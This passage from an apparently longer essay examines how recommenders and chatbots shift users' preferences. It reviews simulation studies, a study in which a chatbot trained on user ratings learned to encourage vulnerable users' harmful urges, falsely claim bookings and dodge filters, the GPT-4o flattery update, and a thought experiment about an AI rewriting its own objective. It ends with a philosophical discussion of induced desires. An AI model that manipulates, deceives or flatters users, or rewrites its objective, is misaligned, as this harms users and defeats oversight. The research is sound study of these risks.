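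Sceptics add that viewing records cannot even establish that the man's preferences changed. Perhaps he always liked cycling and the app took six months to detect it. Better prediction and induced change would both increase his clicks, and the operator earns the same from either. To tell them apart, the operator could offer him the same random selection of videos in January and in June. He would choose much the same videos both times if the app had only become better at predicting his choices. If his choices had changed, the operator would still need a comparison group with a different feed to show that the app was responsible, since he might have taken up cycling because a friend did.

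### Recommenders with simulated users

Early work used simulated users, whose preferences the researchers had specified and could therefore track exactly. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a system starts to act on an incentive that was already present. A recommender trained only on immediate clicks gets no credit for later clicks that result from changing a user's tastes, so its training should give it no incentive to change them.

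Their tests showed how easily this protection fails. In one, an agent repeatedly chooses between a selfish move and a patient one. The selfish move gives it half a point more now but a full point less on the next turn. Agents trained only on the present reward learned the selfish move, as intended. The researchers then trained many agents side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents that had recently made the patient move had higher rewards when they were compared, so the procedure tended to copy them, and the patient move became more common. This happened even though the reward was the same as before and no agent had to plan ahead.

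Krueger and colleagues found a similar effect in a simulated news service, where users grow more interested in whatever topic the recommender puts at the top and visit less if they dislike what they see. Copying the best recommenders during training made predictions more accurate and made users' interests drift faster and further. Among recommenders that were right more than 60 per cent of the time, those trained by copying caused more drift than equally accurate ones trained in the ordinary way, which suggests that more of their accuracy came from changes in the users. Some of it may also have come from losing users who were hard to predict, since typically only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps.

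The simulation was designed to make readers' preferences drift, so these results don't measure how much real readers' preferences change. They are evidence about whether a system will shift preferences when it gains from doing so, because changing only the training method changed the system's behaviour.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a setting in which users with certain tastes choose what they like more reliably than other users. A recommender therefore scores higher after shifting people towards those tastes. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender, which maximises the value of the next choice, with a far-sighted one, which maximises the total value over the whole sequence of choices. The table shows the value of the users' choices, judged by three sets of preferences.

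| Recommender | By the preferences users ended up with | By their starting preferences | By the preferences they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Far-sighted | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Far-sighted, trained to do well on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The far-sighted recommender scored highest by changing its users' preferences, but the choices it led them to make had slightly negative value when judged by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender shifted preferences in the same direction, though by less, so preferences can shift even when the system is not rewarded for shifting them. Training on all three measures largely fixed the problem but cut the ordinary score by about 30 per cent, a loss that would matter to a firm that sells advertising.

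A real firm would have to infer its users' preferences from their choices. When Carroll and colleagues did this with a model trained on simulated records, the estimates ranked the recommenders correctly but overrated the worst one, the far-sighted recommender. Judged by users' starting preferences, its estimated score was 1.28, while its actual score was −0.08. The researchers also chose a setting in which a recommender would act on its incentive, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence occurs in practice.

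Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a political news recommender that makes 30 recommendations to each user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, articles from the opposing side strengthen partisan users' preference for their own side. The recommender learned to use about the first quarter of the session to identify a user's side. In the next quarter it mostly recommended the other side's articles, which the user rarely clicked, and in the second half it switched to the user's own side.

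A made-up example shows how changing a user's preferences can increase clicks. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of right-wing ones, and that seeing eight right-wing articles would raise the click rate on left-wing articles to 70 per cent. Thirty left-wing recommendations would bring an average of 12 clicks. Eight right-wing articles followed by 22 left-wing ones would bring 0.8 + 15.4 = 16.2. With only ten recommendations, starting with the eight right-wing articles would bring 2.2 clicks instead of 4, so the recommender needs enough later recommendations to make up for the clicks it loses at the start.

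The study also includes a precise test of whether the gain explains the behaviour. A recommender exploits its users if the same training would have produced different recommendations had recommendations not affected preferences. The simulation's centrist users come close to this condition, because nothing the recommender showed them changed their preferences, and it mostly gave them what they already liked. The gain may have been small. A simpler strategy, which recommended at random for ten steps and then kept to the most successful source, earned similar rewards, although it too would have shown each partisan about three articles from the other side. Training still settled on the polarising strategy every time the researchers repeated it.

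### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Language models can influence a user in many more ways than a system that only chooses the next article. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) further trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot model that had already received safety training. They trained it in four settings, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models.

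| Setting | What the simulated user wants | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful urge, such as taking drugs | Encourage the urge |
| Political questions | Agreement | Agree, however extreme the view |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | A ticket | Claim success, or discourage the trip |
| Advice on a first harmful act, such as smoking | Undecided | Leave out the dangers, so that the user goes ahead |

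The model caters to users' existing wants in the first two settings, but comes closer to shaping their preferences in the other two. When the booking tool is broken, the model cannot supply a ticket, but it can make the user want one less, for instance by asking whether they really want to visit New York in such weather. The council's leaflet about pests and upkeep takes the same approach. In the advice setting, users who went ahead enjoyed the experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, which Williams and colleagues admit is unrealistic.

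The experiment gives good evidence that ratings can cause such behaviour. Before training, the model almost always behaved well in most settings, and the harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed the same behaviour.

Most people may not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers reduced the share of users who did. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to encourage them and to give everyone else proper advice. It identified them from background details, such as signs that a user was gullible or depended heavily on the chatbot. The result held when the descriptions of users did not mention gullibility. At that share, someone who checked 50 random conversations would have more than a one in three chance of seeing none with a vulnerable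 user.

The safeguards did less than the researchers expected. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data barely reduced the harmful behaviour, even when they made up three quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the data worked better, but not reliably. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about tickets, but the model discouraged trips instead, which is harder for a judge to object to. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. Adding safety examples improved the model's results on those tests without eliminating the harmful behaviour.

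Reading the model's reasoning didn't help much either. When Williams and colleagues had the model write out its thoughts before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. Such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, so it is weak evidence about why the model behaves as it does. Comparing the model before and after training is more informative.

### The GPT-4o update

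Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this and other changes had together weakened the reward that had been limiting flattery. Before the release, some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI released it.

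The episode is better evidence that a model adapts to approval than that AI systems manipulate what users want, though people sometimes cite it as proof of manipulation. Many people already enjoyed flattery before April 2025, so a model could win their approval without changing what they wanted. OpenAI's account explains how ratings can change a model's behaviour, but nobody measured whether users' preferences changed during those few days. To find that out, researchers have to follow people for longer.

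### What weeks of conversation do to people

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. Some had 12 conversations about personal dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o instructed to affirm their views. Others talked to a neutral or a challenging version, or to no AI. Afterwards, people who had talked to the affirming version rated their satisfaction with their real social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group. They still preferred to take advice from friends and family, but their preference for people over the AI was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale.

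These effects are small, and several other possible effects did not appear. People in the flattering group spent as much time with others as people in the neutral group did, felt about as well understood by them and were no less humble about their opinions. The topics were also ones where flattery was likely to matter, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

In a separate experiment, 500 people briefly tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the flattering one. They mostly said that it understood them best, not that its advice was more useful. So a firm that let customers choose would probably end up with a flattering chatbot. But these people chose after a few minutes, so their choice reflects a taste they already had. In the three-week trial, users increasingly felt that the AI understood them, and this feeling grew faster with the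 flattering version, while ratings of helpfulness did not rise. This is at most a hint that a gradual change in users could raise a chatbot's score. The trial cannot show whether training would produce flattery for that reason, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to flatter.

*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that ordinary chatbot use changes preferences. In a 28-day study with OpenAI, 981 participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, they asked participants whether they would choose to discuss personal issues with an AI, and whether they would choose to discuss them with a human. Participants could say yes to both.

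| Daily conversations | Would choose AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Participants were randomly assigned to conversation topics, and the non-personal group hardly changed, so personal conversation itself probably caused most of the shift. But some of the 2,539 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot every day may have been more likely to do so. The answers also show whom people said they would choose, which may differ from whom they actually turned to. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) raise a more general problem with such trials, which is that people who chat on a schedule and know that researchers are logging their conversations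 may not behave like ordinary users.

Shi and colleagues also ran two shorter experiments, in which people said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger and then talked to one or the other, chosen at random, for five minutes. By the paper's counts, about 68 per cent of those who talked to the AI and 62 per cent of those who talked to a stranger had initially wanted an AI. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of the first group and 45.5 per cent of the second wanted an AI next time. The two questions differed slightly in wording, so the comparison is rough, but most of the change seems to have been among those who talked to a stranger, who became less likely to want an AI.

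This is probably because strangers were much less judgmental than participants had feared, and fear of judgment was one of the main reasons for choosing the AI. People who talked to the AI also found it more supportive than they had expected. In both cases, people learned something about a conversation partner, and their derived preference changed as a result. The month-long shift towards AI may also be partly due to this kind of learning.

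In the month-long study, people whose chatbot more often validated their feelings were more likely to prefer AI at the end, even after controlling for their initial preference, and so were people who shared more of their own problems. These correlations don't establish the direction of causation, since someone who is starting to like a chatbot more will tell it more and get more sympathy. The study did not measure whether the shift led users to rate ChatGPT more highly, or whether earlier training had favoured sympathetic replies because they bring people back.

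### Social media feeds

Field experiments on social media are larger and measure political views, some of which are preferences about policy. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to use either the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed before, those who switched to the algorithm became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching the algorithm off for people who were used to it had no detectable effect on their views.

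The table shows these results alongside those of earlier experiments that Gauthier and colleagues review. Affective polarisation is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

| Change | Platform | Effect on political views |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm switched on | X, 2023 | More conservative on policy and current events; none detected on party loyalty or affective polarisation |
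| Algorithm switched off | X, 2023 | None detected |
| Algorithm switched off | Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | None detected |
| Hostile and anti-democratic posts moved up or down | X | Affective polarisation changed |
| Users left the platform | Facebook, 2018 | Less polarisation |
| Users left the platform | Facebook, 2020 | Fewer net votes for Trump, but short of the researchers' own threshold for significance |

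Studies of YouTube and Google's search engine also found little evidence that their algorithms confine people to like-minded content. The evidence supports a modest effect of one feed, in one summer, on some opinions, apparently mainly among Republicans and independents. It does not support the popular belief that feeds steadily radicalise everybody.

The X experiment also does not show that the platform gained from the change in opinions. People who switched to the algorithmic feed used X more than those who did not, but that feed had more entertainment, and its posts had nearly five times as many likes on average. Those posts could have kept people on X even if nobody's political opinions had changed. Nor does the experiment show why the algorithm favoured conservative posts. It may have done so because they held users' attention or because the platform's owner preferred them.

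Finding no effect when users switch an algorithm off is weaker evidence that the algorithm is harmless than it seems. People who were new to X's algorithm started following conservative activists whose posts it showed them. When long-standing users switched it off, they kept the accounts they already followed, so much of what they had come to read stayed in their feeds. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment and may differ in other ways, which could explain part of the difference in results. But if the accounts users kept following explain the lack of effect, an experiment that removes the algorithm after years of use comes too late to detect its initial effects. The platform also uses follows to decide what to show next, so the algorithm had changed the record of what the new users want as well as some of their opinions.

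## Whether people benefit when an induced preference is satisfied

After the council's leaflet campaign, all 100 households have what they want, including the 70 that used to want gardens. If a good life consists of getting what one wants, the council has benefited those 70, at a cost of 3 per household instead of 8. Most people would hesitate to agree, but it is hard to explain where the reasoning goes wrong.

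The philosopher Richard Arneson's 2006 essay *Desire Formation and Human Good* raises a problem for the view that welfare is the satisfaction of a person's desires. If that view is right and a planner can shape which desires people form, it seems the planner should give people whatever desires are easiest to satisfy. Arneson took this as a reason to doubt that welfare is only the satisfaction of desires. John Rawls had made a similar complaint in 1982, writing that people who accept such a theory must be ready to abandon any attachment or loyalty for the sake of greater overall satisfaction.

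The premise about the planner's power is the easiest to accept. Even a planner who can shift only a few desires has to decide which way to shift them, as parents and teachers do every day.

The conclusion needs some correction because most versions of the theory add up satisfied desires and subtract frustrated ones, giving stronger desires more weight. Under these versions, the planner should create strong desires that take few resources to satisfy, like the passion for paving. Zwarthoed (2015), in *Cheap Preferences and Intergenerational Justice*, draws another complication from Arneson's essay, that people with expensive tastes may work harder and so produce more for everyone.

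The argument also relies on the unstated premise that a planner should do whatever makes people's lives go best. Most philosophers who resist the conclusion reject either this premise or the theory of welfare.

### A craving that is always met

The best-known case against the desire-satisfaction theory of welfare comes from Derek Parfit's *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (1984). Parfit offers to inject you with a drug that will make you wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another dose. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful, though the desire becomes very painful if you don't satisfy it within an hour. Parfit will give you ample supplies, so this will never happen. You would rather not be addicted and will always regret it, but only mildly, because the main inconvenience is carrying the drug around.

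If the craving has a strength of 10 and the wish to be free of it has a strength of 2, each day adds 10 − 2 = 8 to your total, which makes 2,920 in a year. A theory that adds up satisfied desires therefore implies that the injection greatly improves your life, which Parfit finds implausible.

Christoph Fehige gives an example without the craving or the regret. We paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red and give Kate a pill that makes her wish it were red. Fehige asks whether we have really done her a favour (quoted in Dietz 2023, *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*).

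Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, defends the theory against Parfit's case. Parfit holds that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. So if you strongly want the injection, notice it happening and go on wanting it, you are enjoying it by Parfit's own account. Giving you the drug is then like introducing you to coffee, which you come to crave each morning and always get. Heathwood compares your regret to that of someone whose strict religious upbringing makes them disapprove of an innocent pleasure. It would be best to lose the disapproval, but the pleasure is still worth having.

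This reply works well for the drug case but less well for Kate's, since she might live in Norway and never learn what colour the tree is. Defenders could exclude her wish by saying that only desires about one's own life affect welfare. But a different pill could make her want to live at an odd-numbered address, which she already does, and it is no easier to see what she would gain from that.

Parfit points out that ignoring every desire a person would prefer not to have would rule out too much. Somebody in severe pain has an intense desire for it to stop and would much prefer not to have that desire. If that desire did not count, the pain could not be bad for them.

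### Preferences about a life as a whole

Parfit's own solution is to count only what he calls global preferences, which concern one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become an addict, and later you would prefer to stop being one. Your desires for the drug each morning don't count separately, because you already took them into account when you formed those preferences.

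Parfit also thinks global preferences give a better answer to a choice between fifty superb years and an endless life that is barely worth living. Adding up daily satisfactions eventually favours the endless life, but he would prefer the fifty years.

Heathwood doubts that we can rely on a preference for fifty years of life over a far longer but much less good one. He imagines a series of lives that starts with the fifty years. Each new life is twice as long as the last and about 95 per cent as good in each year, and seems better overall. After 90 steps, a year is only about 1 per cent as good as it was at the start, but someone who welcomed every step should also accept the result. People may prefer the fifty years because they cannot imagine the longer life properly.

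Global preferences offer even less protection against a planner who can change them too. In another of Heathwood's cases, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a pill that will gradually make you want them and forget your old life. You would satisfy more of your desires than if you stayed. You might also be glad, looking at your life as a whole, that you accepted. Parfit judges each possible life by the preferences the person would have in it, so his theory can count this change as a benefit.

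The same applies to removing a frustrated desire. A woman might always have wanted to be a concert pianist and never come close. If a pill replaces this ambition with a wholehearted preference for the life she has, she goes from lacking what she most wants to having it.

Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but he would still turn it down and does not think this irrational. So he keeps the theory of welfare and denies that a person must choose whatever life would be best for them. A planner could likewise leave people's attachments unchanged even if changing them would raise their welfare.

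Dale Dorsey, whose view Dietz discusses, proposes that what people owe themselves in such choices is to pursue what they would want whether or not they took the action in question. In his example, adapted from Arneson, an athlete with Olympic ambitions and mixed prospects could take a pill that would make him want only to be competent at shuffleboard. Dorsey grants that the pill would increase the athlete's welfare but thinks he has no reason of self-interest to take it. Dietz replies that people who find the pill tragic surely think it would make the athlete worse off. If it made him better off, respect for his ambitions would be a reason against it, but a large enough gain in welfare could outweigh that reason.

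### Satisfying desires and creating satisfied ones

Brian Barry suggested in 1989 that the problem is how people read the theory. His slogan was "We are in favor of making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires." On this view, painting the tree red would help Kate if she already wanted it red, but giving her that wish would not.

Philosophers also disagree about whether the value lies in satisfying a desire or in the thing desired. McNaughton and Garrard (1996) review an exchange in which Österberg takes the first view and Rabinowicz the second. Anyone who values satisfaction itself has an obvious reason to produce more of it, as they might with pleasure.

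Fehige gives another reason to deny that the pill benefits Kate. He holds that a frustrated desire is bad for a person, while a satisfied one is merely not bad. Giving Kate a desire and then satisfying it therefore leaves her neither better nor worse off.

The table applies these views to a household that wants a garden and has none. A satisfied desire is worth 1 and a frustrated one −1, except on Fehige's view, where a satisfied desire is worth 0. The household starts at −1 on every view.

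| What counts | It gets a garden | It stops caring about gardens | It comes to want the paving it already has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied minus frustrated desires | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Frustrated desires only (Fehige) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the desire it already had (Barry) | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Fehige's view gives a planner no reason to create desires in order to satisfy them, but it doesn't rule out removing frustrated ones. On that view, removing a household's desire for a garden is exactly as good for the household as building the garden. At the council's prices, leaflets that leave people indifferent to gardens do 2.67 times as much good per unit of money as building, compared with 1.33 times if satisfied desires also count as good. The view also implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never having existed, and that a life with any unsatisfied desire is worse than never having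 existed. Fehige accepts these implications, but few others would.

Barry's view resists both manipulations but can still allow some desires to be removed. If a smoker wants to lose the craving for cigarettes, a doctor who removes the craving gives them something they already want. A mother whose son is missing does not want to stop wanting him back, so a pill that made her indifferent would not satisfy any desire she has.

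There are still good reasons to doubt this view. Introducing a friend to a dish or a hobby they will come to love seems to benefit them. Dietz adds that giving someone a desire they can never satisfy seems to harm them, so it would be odd if giving them a desire that is satisfied did nothing for them. The view also makes it hard to explain why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no plans for the future, because most of what would be good in the child's later life would satisfy desires it does not have yet.

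The view is also hard to state precisely. Suppose a hypnotist plans to make a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*, a medieval French poem. Once she wants the book, owning it seems to benefit her. A friend who hears of the plan and orders a copy in advance also seems to benefit her. So her future desire has to count as a reason for the friend to order the book, but not as a reason for the hypnotist to create the desire.

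A rule that ignored desires with the wrong kind of origin would imply that she gains nothing from the book even after the hypnosis. A rule that ignored all future desires would leave people with no reason to save for things they will want only later. In Dietz's view, the formula that comes closest makes the benefit depend on who is judging. For someone making a decision, satisfying a desire counts only if the desire will exist whatever that person decides. This gives the right answers for the hypnotist and the friend, but it also means that the same life can go well from one person's standpoint and badly from another's. It also implies that if the woman cannot stop the hypnotist, she has to regard the plan as good for her.

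Removing desires is also a problem for this formula. Suppose that whether a household keeps wanting a garden depends on whether the council sends it leaflets. On one reading of the formula, the council could then ignore the desire altogether and conclude that even building the garden would not benefit the household.

Even without a complete theory, the book's example separates two questions that the council might confuse: whether it deserves credit for changing what people want, and whether they benefit when the new preference is satisfied. The council may deserve no credit for making 70 households content with paving. But once they sincerely prefer paving, a new council that dug it up and planted roses would probably not be helping them.

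### Desires that shrink to fit

People's desires also adapt to their circumstances when nobody is trying to change what they want. A preference that has shrunk or shifted in this way is called an adaptive preference. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster took the fable as his model in "Sour Grapes" (in *Utilitarianism and Beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams, 1982), where he asked why satisfied wants should be the test of a just society if people's wants depend on what that society lets them have.

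The economist Amartya Sen argued that very deprived people often learn to take pleasure in small mercies and stop wanting what they have no hope of getting, so counting their satisfied desires hides how badly off they are. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described severely malnourished women in an Indian village with no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger until a government programme encouraged them to expect better. If frustrated desires are all that matters, the programme harmed these women by making them want more than they had.

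Some of these cases are less damaging to preference theories than they look. A preference is a comparison between options, and a woman who never thinks about clean water may still choose it at once if somebody offers it. In that case she preferred it all along, and a preference theorist can count her as badly off for lacking it. This reply does not work for somebody who would sincerely turn the offer down.

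Adaptation can also be a real improvement. A pianist who loses the use of a hand may spend a few miserable years and then discover that she loves teaching. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and others sometimes dismiss these reports as adaptation. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has objected that those who do so assume what they need to show. Without an independent reason to think the disability makes life worse, a disabled person's contentment is no more suspect than anyone else's.

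The benefit of adapting to a constraint is also separate from the harm the constraint did. If the pianist's life was worth 8 before the injury, 3 while she grieved and 7 once she was teaching, adapting raised its value by 4, but the injury still left it 1 lower than before. Her adapting would not excuse a hospital that could have saved her hand.

The Stoics went further and trained themselves to want little. Elster distinguishes this deliberate self-change from the fox's, which happens without the fox noticing and works by belittling what it cannot have. Both leave fewer frustrated desires, so they are equivalent if those are all that count. On Barry's view they differ, because the Stoic wanted to change and the fox did not. But even a chosen change may be a response to injustice. The Stoic Epictetus had been a slave, and his calm acceptance of life did not make slavery any better.

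### Cheap preferences for the next generation

Children acquire many of their first preferences before they are able to choose, so they cannot consent to them. This makes Arneson's argument hardest to avoid when one generation shapes the preferences of the next. If all that matters is how well our descendants satisfy their preferences, it would be acceptable to use up the planet's resources as long as we raised children who didn't mind the loss.

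Zwarthoed asks what would follow if preference satisfaction were the best account of welfare, though she does not think it is. By her standard, each generation must leave the next with prospects for satisfying its informed preferences at least as good as those it inherited. Since resources are limited, this standard permits teaching children preferences that take fewer resources to satisfy, and requires it if there is no other way to keep their prospects equal.

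She first denies that preferences that are cheap to satisfy are always for worthless things. Watching sunsets costs nothing, and many people think it well worth doing. And a well-informed person would not come to prefer a diet that was cheap because it was inadequate.

The more serious worry is that such an education would violate children's autonomy. Zwarthoed replies that adults cannot avoid shaping children's tastes, since they have to feed, clothe and house them. In rich countries, much of the remaining influence comes from advertisers, and she cites research that children under eight do not understand that advertisements are trying to sell them something. She concludes that autonomy about consumption can only be a result of education, not a condition that educators must respect from the start. Parents may teach frugal habits if they also equip children to examine those habits and reject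 them later.

Conditioning children so thoroughly that they never wanted anything else would be more reliable, but Zwarthoed argues that it would be bad for them even if only satisfaction matters. She imagines people raised as vegans whose bodies stop using plant protein efficiently. If their upbringing has left them too ashamed to eat meat, they will keep to a diet that no longer suits them. Children also pick up religious and sexual values that may fit them badly, and they need to be able to question these. She thinks that people who can revise those values will also be able to revise their food preferences.

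This defence depends on conditioning being imperfect. If educators could give every child only desires that suited the child's body and circumstances, the aim of satisfying desires would not by itself give them a reason to teach children to think for themselves. Anyone who still objected to the conditioning would have to value autonomy for its own sake.

Because autonomous children may change their minds, their parents have to save more. Suppose a frugal life takes 4 units of resources and an expensive one takes 10. If 100 children were perfectly conditioned to want a frugal life, 400 units would be enough. If 20 of them later develop expensive tastes, the group needs 80 × 4 + 20 × 10 = 520 units. That is still much less than the 1,000 it would need if everybody had expensive tastes.

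Parents do not have to save enough for every taste their children could develop. Zwarthoed borrows a test from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who holds that the variety of options matters more than their number. A choice between a flat in the city and a cottage in the country is more meaningful than one between many nearly identical houses. She admits that turning this into a savings policy would take more research.

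Parents may also have to consume less themselves, since children tend to copy what adults do. Zwarthoed quotes the Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs, who made a point of wearing clothes his sons had outgrown. This gives parents and teachers a reason to consume less, but someone without children or pupils could go on as before.

### Informed preferences and lists of goods

Zwarthoed counts only informed preferences, following an account that Arneson defended around 1990. On that account, welfare is the satisfaction of the preferences people would have about their own lives if they thought calmly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. This excludes a dislike of gardens based on a false leaflet about pests.

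The informed-preference theory does not exclude every induced preference. Kate could know everything about trees, pills and opera houses and still wish that the tree were red. Dietz makes the same point about people who would keep a new desire after fully informed reflection. Parfit discusses Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes that the man knows he could do important mathematics instead. If the man still prefers counting grass, the theory implies that doing so is best for him. It implies the same about a well-informed sadist who most wants to hurt people without getting caught.

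The account also gives up some of the respect for people's own judgment that made preferences attractive. A planner who aims at what residents would want if they were better informed can overrule what they say they want, and someone has to estimate that hypothetical preference. For example, the council might claim that any household that understood the upkeep would choose paving.

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare*, argues that informed preferences also fail as a measure of welfare because people care about which preferences they have. The paper's example is Paul, a struggling artist who rates his life at 0.8, where 1 is the best life open to him. He rates life as a rich banker with a banker's tastes at only 0.3, because he does not want to become someone who sees no value in art. If he became that person, he would rate the banker's life at 1. Nobody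 has deceived or coerced him, and both ratings are fully informed, so more information cannot settle which one measures his welfare.

Theories based on a list of goods avoid this difficulty by holding that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples include knowledge, developing one's abilities and being a good parent. On such a theory, neither the addictive drug nor Kate's pill adds anything good to a life. Removing a frustrated desire may spare somebody distress, but it does not give them what they lacked. Removing a desire for knowledge may leave them worse off even if they feel more content. Parfit also lists being manipulated as a possible evil, so inducing a preference could do a person harm that satisfying it later would not cancel.

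The drawback is that a list can count people as better off for having goods that mean nothing to them. Voorhoeve tries to limit this by listing only what people with very different values recognise as important, such as health, leisure, time with family and success in one's main projects. His list also includes the means to keep or develop the tastes one wants to have, so Paul would benefit from whatever helped him stay an artist. Using one list for everybody does not fully respect each person's own view of their good. Voorhoeve replies that no preference-based measure can fully respect it either, once people's views about which preferences to have can change.

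Parfit ends with a view that combines the two approaches. Perhaps knowledge, love and beauty have little value for someone who does not care about them, and satisfying a desire has little value if its object is worthless. What is good for people would then be having worthwhile things and strongly wanting them. On this view, a teacher who gets a bored child to love the music already playing at home benefits the child by adding the desire that was missing. The value of the council's leaflets would likewise depend on whether life without a garden left households with something worth wanting, such as free weekends.

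## Which preferences should judge a change: earlier, current or later ones

The 2007 forum question was whether it would be easier to change people's preferences than to change the universe. Changing preferences serves an objective only if the objective counts the preferences people end up with. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai (2010) therefore asks whether counting different preferences would help. Wei Dai imagines a very capable AI system that maximises the total satisfaction of everyone who exists at any time in the history it brings about. The system can score well by persuading people to be content with the world as it is, or by killing everyone and creating people who are easier to please.

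Suppose the system instead counts only the people alive when it makes a decision, with the preferences they have then. Most of them would object to being killed or persuaded to want something else, so it has less reason to do either. But people are born and die, so the objective keeps changing. Say today's residents want to keep a park, and the system predicts that in 80 years a new population will want an airport there. If its design stays the same, it will eventually build the airport. That would be a loss by its current objective, which gives unborn people no weight. A system that can modify itself would therefore do best to rewrite its objective so that it counts today's residents forever. Wei Dai doubts that any utilitarian would want the preferences of people alive at one arbitrary date to determine the whole future.

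One reader replied that only a badly programmed system would do this, because the rule "In each year, serve whoever is alive that year" never changes, and freezing the list of people would break it. This is right, but a system that follows that rule would again have a reason to make future people easy to please. Other readers pointed out that living people often care about their descendants, which gives unborn people some weight, but only as much as the living choose to give them.

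Wei Dai also considers the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion to count everybody, including the dead and people who could exist but never will. If every logically possible set of preferences had equal weight, the total would always be zero, because for each possible person who wants the park there is another who wants it gone just as strongly. To get any other result, somebody would have to choose unequal weights.

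### A model of changing preferences

The same problem can arise within one person's life. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues use her case to introduce the model behind their example of Bob and the conspiracy theories.

The model has five parts: the possible states of the world, the possible states of the person's mind, the system's possible actions, a rule for what happens next, and a reward function for each state of mind. A state of mind, written θ, includes anything that affects how the person rates things, such as beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The rule takes the current state of the world, the current θ and the system's action, and gives the probability of each possible combination of next world state and next θ. The reward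 function for each θ rates every possible step, including steps the person would live through in a different state of mind. For example, the rating Alice gives today to a meal she would eat next month can differ from the rating she gives it next month.

The model puts the idea of an influence incentive into symbols. If a policy is a system's rule for choosing actions, there is an influence incentive when, for every best policy π*,

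P(course of θ | π*) ≠ P(course of θ | doing nothing).

The definition includes side effects. An objective that rewards a system only for acting at random would meet it if random actions happened to change people, even though the system would gain nothing from the change. The definition also requires specifying what counts as doing nothing, which is awkward for a news feed that has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use ordinary news as the default and concede that the choice is somewhat arbitrary.

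The full version of Bob's case also includes his ratings for being left alone. While he is sceptical, he rates a conspiracy theory at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once he is a believer, he rates the theory at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system then leaves him alone for one step, he becomes sceptical again.

If the system plans one step ahead, leaving him alone scores 10 and showing him theories scores −100. Over two steps, leaving him alone still scores higher, by 20 to 0. Over three, showing him theories scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, compared with 30 for leaving him alone, and each further step adds 90 to the difference. The table shows how the three-step result depends on which preferences the system uses to rate the steps.

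| Preferences used | Showing him theories | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each step | 100 | 30 |
| Those he has at the end | 300 | 30 |
| Those he had at the start | −300 | 30 |
| A believer's, whatever happens | 300 | −300 |

No policy is best by both sets of preferences, so somebody has to decide which to use. Bob could try to protect himself by rating the first theory at −1,000. But a believer could also exaggerate how much he enjoys theories, and neither would have a reason to stop exaggerating.

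### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences to use when judging a change. They find that each either encourages influence that people would object to or tends to rule out useful help.

| Objective | What the system maximises | How it can fail |
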